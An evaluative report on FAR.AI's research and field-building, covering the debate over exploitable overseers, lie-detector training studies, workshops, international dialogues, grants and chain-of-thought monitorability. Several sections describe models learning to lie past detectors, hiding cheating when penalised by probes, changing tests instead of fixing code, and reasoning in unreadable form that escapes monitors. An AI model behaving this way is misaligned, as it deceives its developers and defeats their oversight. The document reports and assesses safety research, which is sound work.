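Gleave still thought the extra feedback could be a serious obstacle. If people have to correct most exploits one at a time, the feedback needed could grow exponentially. KataGo's trouble with slight variations of the same attack suggests this worry is reasonable. Gleave also thought that human feedback worked well in 2023 because it mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Teaching a model superhuman abilities would take much more training, and people might not supply feedback fast enough. For some tasks, they might not be able to judge the answers at all.

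Gleave's main concern was that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, might create a part of the system that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or might only make it better at hiding. Greenblatt doubted that a few short-lived exploits would much affect a model's general behaviour. Gleave admitted that the effect was uncertain, but said he would worry about exploitable overseers regardless.

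They narrowed the disagreement without settling it. Greenblatt's argument is stronger for tasks where people can recognise a bad answer, and the table's "high" risk for ordinary reward models looks overstated there. Gleave's is stronger for other tasks, although in 2023 he had little direct evidence about them. His worry that correcting a model teaches it to hide bad behaviour was easier to test, and FAR.AI later tested it.

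### Training models against lie detectors

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when developers use a lie detector to help train a model, a method they called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). Lie detectors for AI can be very accurate, but many researchers avoid using them in training because the model might learn to beat them.

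The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI about rumours of a problem. The AI's instructions include the fact that the app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies that anything happened. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted something earlier in the conversation.

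The detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activity of the original model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data, in which they assumed expensive, reliable judges had identified the lies. They then used it to label the rest. If the detector flagged an answer, a simulated expert judged it. Otherwise, it was judged by a simulated cheap judge, which rated a good lie above the truth.

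An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer earned 1, and a detected lie lost 1. The labels ranked an undetected lie above the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie above the truth about 12% of the time. The main system therefore had an incentive to lie, as long as it could get past the detector.

Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on these labels. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers, a reward model scores them, and the model learns from the scores. DPO trains the model directly on the existing pairs of answers, so it never gets to try out new lies. Three of their runs show how far the results varied:

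| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Final answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model produced undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

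So the same method can produce a mostly honest model or one that has learned to evade its detector. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, less room for the model to explore, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. The detector still scored many of the evasive model's lies as more suspicious than true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

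These results confirm that a main system can learn to exploit a weak helper, but they only partly answer Greenblatt. The researchers fixed the labels before reinforcement learning began, so no human judge could notice the new lies and correct the reward model. Greenblatt had also suggested in 2023 that DPO would avoid the problem because it has no separate reward model. DPO did much better, but it still picked up some of the dishonesty in the labels. Gleave had said at the time that DPO probably made reward hacking less visible without eliminating it.

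### What happens with larger models

The 2025 experiments found no clear effect of model size, and in theory size could either help or hurt. Lies are easier to detect in larger models, but larger models also make better reward models, which could learn more precisely which lies go unpunished. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models up to 32 billion. It let every model move the same distance from its starting point to make the comparison fair.

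With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The Qwen results were noisier but showed the same trend at high detection rates. With weaker detectors the trend was less reliable, and the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size.

The improvement came even though larger reward models showed a stronger preference for undetected lies when detectors were weaker. Larger main systems made up for this by starting reinforcement learning more honest, and the penalty kept them close to that starting point. This is more encouraging for developers who begin with an honest model than for those trying to make a dishonest model honest.

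Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version that would need experts only to train the detector. It gives a negative reward to every flagged answer instead of sending it to an expert. With good detectors, the rate of undetected deception was roughly 10–20%, similar to the rate with the standard method.

False alarms were the biggest practical problem. Detectors often flagged truthful answers when they were trained on different data from the main system. For Qwen models, such a detector flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Developers would therefore need examples of lies from the kind of work the model will do, which may be hard to collect if such lies are rare or if experts can't recognise them.

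The experiments also left out lies based on information outside the conversation, and models that reason at length before answering. Lies about a model's own plans, which matter most for Gleave's argument, would probably depend on information outside the conversation.

### Whether better safeguards mean safer training

By July 2026, Gleave had become more optimistic about stopping people from misusing AI, he told The Cognitive Revolution. Little of that optimism applies directly to helpers inside training, because a training process can make a huge number of attempts and gets a score for each one, while a person misusing a chatbot may lose their account after a few failures. In this respect, the training process is more like the Go attackers than the leaderboard's fixed jailbreaks.

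Updating a filter can stop an old jailbreak, but the main system may keep behavior it learned from a faulty reward model even after a developer corrects that model. The suggestion to return to an earlier checkpoint addresses this problem, but SOLiD did not test it.

One part of the safeguards approach, accepting false positives, does seem to transfer. SOLiD-Defer penalizes honest answers that look suspicious, much as cautious chatbots refuse some harmless questions. Even when the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of the truthful answers, deception did not get worse. The study did not measure whether this made the models less capable.

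Developers also have more control over training than over an outside attacker. They can choose the training method, limit how much it changes the model, and stop when something looks wrong. Gleave was fairly optimistic for these reasons in his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, before the leaderboard existed. He suggested training with a simple lie detector and keeping a more thorough test separate, to check that the model had become honest and hadn't just learned to pass the detector. He thought careful work of this kind could get developers to human-level AI and perhaps slightly further. He did not know whether it would work beyond that, because people could no longer give reliable feedback on many tasks.

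Commercial training may be moving away from the conditions that worked in these experiments. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties for moving away from the starting model. Developers also rely more on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues have not yet tried SOLiD on these tasks, where models already sometimes cheat by changing the tests instead of fixing the program.

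## Workshops, scientific dialogues, shared offices and grants

FAR.AI has given two reasons for building up the field as well as doing its own research. In *What's New at FAR.AI*, it argued that the AI safety field was still small compared with the problem, so it needed more contributors as well as more productive ones. In its current strategy, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, it aims more narrowly to "build a broader research field around our initial ideas". This narrower aim is met only if other people carry FAR.AI's own ideas further, whereas a capable researcher taking up any useful safety problem would serve the broader one. That makes the narrower aim harder to achieve but easier to check.

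### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's main events are the Alignment Workshops, which last one or two days and often take place alongside a large machine learning conference, when many researchers are already in town. According to *Alignment Workshop talks*, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first. FAR.AI hosted the second, in New Orleans, and has run the series since. The attendance figures come from FAR.AI's own recaps, such as *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) and *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

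| Workshop | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 2023 | 80 |
| New Orleans | December 2023 | 149 |
| Vienna | July 2024 | 129 |
| Santa Cruz | October 2024 | 160 |
| Singapore | April 2025 | over 150 |
| San Diego | December 2025 | over 300 |
| London | March 2026 | over 200 |
| Seoul | July 2026 | nearly 200 |

The seven workshops FAR.AI hosted had about 1,300 attendances in total. The number of individual attendees is smaller because some people attended more than one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, for example, spoke in New Orleans, San Diego and London.

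FAR.AI wants researchers to leave its workshops with a better grasp of the risks, a research direction and people to work with. The early programme suited newcomers. In New Orleans, Gleave surveyed the field and another speaker jailbroke GPT-3.5 live (*NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, 2024). Later programmes assumed more knowledge. In San Diego, Sam Bowman of Anthropic went through a 60-page report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developer, and the main funders of alignment research spoke on a panel (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). In London, two officials from the EU AI Office explained how the rules for leading developers work in practice. The workshops now seem to serve people already in the field at least as much as people who might join it.

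FAR.AI offers testimonials on its *Events* page as evidence of success. Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, calls the workshop "my go-to event in alignment". Praise from someone so senior shows that the workshops attract the right people, but it doesn't show that they lead people to start working on safety, since Dragan did not need a workshop to do so.

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) is a more detailed account by a newcomer who attended the London workshop during a research fellowship. It describes three or four scheduled meetings a day about a project on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then gave feedback as if reviewing a paper. A chat over coffee led to a possible collaboration.

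That is close to what FAR.AI hopes for, although it is one person's impression from the same month. Applicants had to describe their experience and interest in alignment, and by the newcomer's estimate only about 15% of the fellows who applied were invited. This selectivity probably made the conversations better, but it favours people who are already in the field. The fellowship had already brought this person into the field, and the workshop then made them more productive.

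### Smaller workshops and FAR.AI's own ideas

Some smaller workshops have had more tangible results. In April 2024, FAR.AI gathered scientists who wanted to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The meeting led to a position paper on the principles of "Guaranteed Safe AI", according to *Past Events*. The scientists had already arrived at similar approaches independently, and the workshop contributed a shared agenda.

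AI control, which started at Redwood Research, has grown faster. About 200 people came to the conference that Redwood and FAR.AI co-hosted in April 2026.

Training models with lie detectors is probably the best example involving one of FAR.AI's own ideas. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI gave a short talk on it in San Diego. Two months later, FAR.AI brought roughly 25 researchers from AI developers, government institutes and universities to San Francisco to find out where they agreed about detecting deception, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*.

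A related study, the *Obfuscation Atlas*, then tested what happens when developers penalise a model for possible deception flagged by a similar detector, called a probe. A stronger penalty mostly taught models to hide their cheating, but in some settings models worked honestly where those trained without the probe had cheated. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind presented the study in London, and Cundy did so in Seoul. It also earned an honourable mention at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as FAR.AI noted in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The idea clearly has an audience outside FAR.AI, but it is less clear whether any of the events led someone new to work on it.

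### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The workshops are for working researchers, while the International Dialogues on AI Safety are for prominent scientists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. FAR.AI ran it with the Ditchley Foundation and CHAI, a research centre at UC Berkeley.

Each of the three dialogues that FAR.AI lists in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* ended in a public statement. The Oxford statement called for global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists recommended red lines that AI development should not cross. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to prepare for emergencies.

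In his July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said that scientific agreement of this kind ultimately has to turn into corporate and political will. He thought the United States and China could settle on broadly similar safety standards, perhaps by making access to each other's markets depend on them, because neither wants terrorists to get help with weapons. He was much more doubtful that both countries would agree to pause development until some research advance arrived.

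The dialogues have produced agreement between leading Chinese and Western scientists on red lines. Their effect on policy is harder to see, because the statements don't bind any government or company, and FAR.AI mentions no resulting policy in its accounts of the dialogues. The agreement may still be useful if governments later decide to negotiate and want a starting point.

After working with FAR.AI on the Oxford meeting, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, which took over the dialogues. FAR.AI hosted the forum from 2023 until it became independent in May 2025, and writes in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that it always intended the arrangement to be temporary. Gleave joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. Besides running the dialogues, the forum now does research and advises other groups on international cooperation.

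This was a successful case of incubation. FAR.AI supplied experience and a legal home, then gave up an event that brought it considerable prestige. It has also kept its own contacts in Asia. Speakers from Alibaba, Fudan University and Tsinghua University took part in the Seoul workshop. Later that month, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) announced the organization's first office abroad.

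### Conferences for policymakers

The Technical Innovations for AI Policy conferences bring technical experts together with officials and legislators in Washington. The experts are meant to explain what is technically possible so that policymakers can write rules that would work.

More than 150 people attended the first conference, in mid-2025. FAR.AI organised it with the RAND Corporation and two other think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for a New American Security. One of the proposals presented there was a bill from Congressman Bill Foster that would make AI chips verify their location, to prevent smuggling. Another was the RAISE Act, which would require safety plans and outside audits from leading AI companies, according to FAR.AI's press release. Legislators had already written both proposals, and the conference gave the proposals an informed audience.

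Over 200 people attended the second conference, in March 2026, to discuss whether tests, standards and companies' safety frameworks could keep up with AI. FAR.AI plans a Brussels edition for February 2027, six months after the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and a third Washington conference that April.

These conferences could matter a great deal if they improve even one important law. But they are the hardest of FAR.AI's events to assess, because many factors shape a law and the officials involved have many advisers.

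### FAR.Labs

FAR.Labs, the shared office in downtown Berkeley, opened in March 2023. It is meant to give AI safety researchers a place to work with few distractions and plenty of chances to talk to one another. It provides desks, meeting rooms, daily lunch and dinner, and a weekly seminar that FAR.AI also streams online.

About six months after opening, FAR.Labs had about 30 members and a target of 40 to 50, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. It reached about 40 by December 2023 and then stayed roughly the same size, with over 40 members according to a 2025 job notice, *Co-working Space Manager*. Most early members came from four organisations, including FAR.AI and MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers.

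The office was still open in late 2026. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks. FAR.AI says on its *Programs* page that it prices longer memberships to cover operating costs, but doesn't list a price there. It originally planned to run the office on members' fees and use grants for programmes, visitors and workshops. Donors still contribute a fair amount. Open Philanthropy's grant of $1.7 million over three years comes to about $14,000 a year for each of 40 members.

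Whether this is good value depends on what the members would have done otherwise. Most would presumably have worked on AI safety somewhere else, so the benefit is how much better they work at FAR.Labs. According to the 2025 job notice, the new manager would track how much people used the space and how satisfied they were. Those figures would indicate whether members like the office, but not whether meeting there led them to start projects together.

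### Grants to other researchers

FAR.AI also funds academics and independent researchers out of a $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It considers only people nominated by established experts, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. It promises public calls for proposals "soon".

The *Programs* page lists four grants, without amounts:

- Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley is trying to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, in games such as chess and Go.
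- Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara is building automated tools for attacking language models to find their weaknesses.
- Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland is working on alignment that survives jailbreaks and further training.
- Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is studying several ways in which superhuman systems can fail, such as poisoned training data.

All four are close to FAR.AI's own interests in attacks and superhuman systems, so the grants fit the narrow aim of building a field around its ideas better than most of the workshops do.

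It makes sense for a large funder to hand some decisions to a research group. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers routinely describe a shortage of staff as the limit on how much they give. But FAR.AI has the same shortage, so it relies on experts' nominations. This is quick, and experts can probably spot good work in their own area, but they can only nominate people they know about. That makes the programme a poor way to find new contributors.

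In July 2026, Gleave announced a more open programme, with $2 million for research on making open-weight models safer, and invited researchers who needed money or computing power to get in touch. The area looks neglected. At the Seoul workshop, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI argued that almost nobody had seriously tried to make open models safe on their own terms.

The programme's funding is useful but would cover few large experiments. Properly testing the approach Gleave prefers, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, requires training models from scratch. Gleave estimated that a run costs about $100,000 for a small model similar to Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and about $2 million for a 120-billion-parameter model. The entire budget could pay for around 20 small runs or one large one.

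### Measuring careers and research

FAR.AI wrote in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its events had convened "thousands" of researchers and policymakers. The theory of change depends on what attendees do after the events, which is harder to measure than attendance.

The best evidence on field-building in general comes from Coefficient Giving, FAR.AI's main funder. In 2020 and again in 2023, its staff asked a few hundred people who worked on reducing global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. They did this partly to evaluate their own grants, as *The case for AI safety capacity building work* explains. The staff took the answers as a sign that earlier field-building had large effects on people who now work on AI safety.

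This evidence gives some support to FAR.AI's bet, but it has three weaknesses. People who went to an event and then lost interest are unlikely to be in the sample. Respondents may also misjudge what changed their minds. And the second survey took place in the year the Alignment Workshops began, so it provides little evidence about them.

Organisers can also survey their own participants. Magdalena Wache did this four months after a European retreat for people working on AI safety and added the results to *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (2023). Only 36 people replied, about 54% of the participants, and those who got the most out of the retreat were probably the most likely to answer. But waiting a few months lets people report what they did instead of what they planned to do. Organisers can also ask specific questions, such as how many new people participants would feel comfortable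 asking for a small professional favour. The average answer at one such retreat was 6.7.

FAR.AI could measure the effects of its events better because it turns some applicants away. Its application form for London asked people about their experience, their goals and whom they hoped to meet. A year after an event, FAR.AI could contact applicants it had narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, and compare how many in each group had started a safety project, found a collaborator or changed jobs. The groups would be small and some rejected applicants would have gone to other events, but a large difference would be much stronger evidence than a testimonial.

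### When developers have something to lose

Gleave described a different kind of limit in July 2026. FAR.AI had recently run a workshop on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can follow the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In today's models, this text often includes statements that the model is being tested or plans to deceive someone, which helps developers find mistakes and dangerous behaviour.

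Developers could lose this advantage by accidentally training models to write more acceptable reasoning, or by building models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. At this workshop, developers resisted a proposal to notify each other before training such models. The proposal would have left them free to train a neuralese model without having to explain how. Gleave called the notice "one bit of information", but many developers still feared giving away intellectual property.

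Their worry has some basis. If rivals learn that a leading company is about to pay for a neuralese model, they can infer that the approach looks promising, which may be very useful to them even without the details. But if companies won't share this much, a workshop is unlikely to persuade them to make larger concessions. Gleave blamed a huge amount of distrust between the companies.

The developers' own industry body had already suggested weaker measures. In January, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended that companies publish tests of how readable their models' reasoning is and, "all else equal", avoid training that reasoning to look nice. That wording lets each company decide when other considerations justify such training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed four indicators that developers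 should disclose and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one.

In September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to share evidence of how model designs and training methods affect readability. This is considerably more than the advance notice companies had resisted giving at FAR.AI's workshop.
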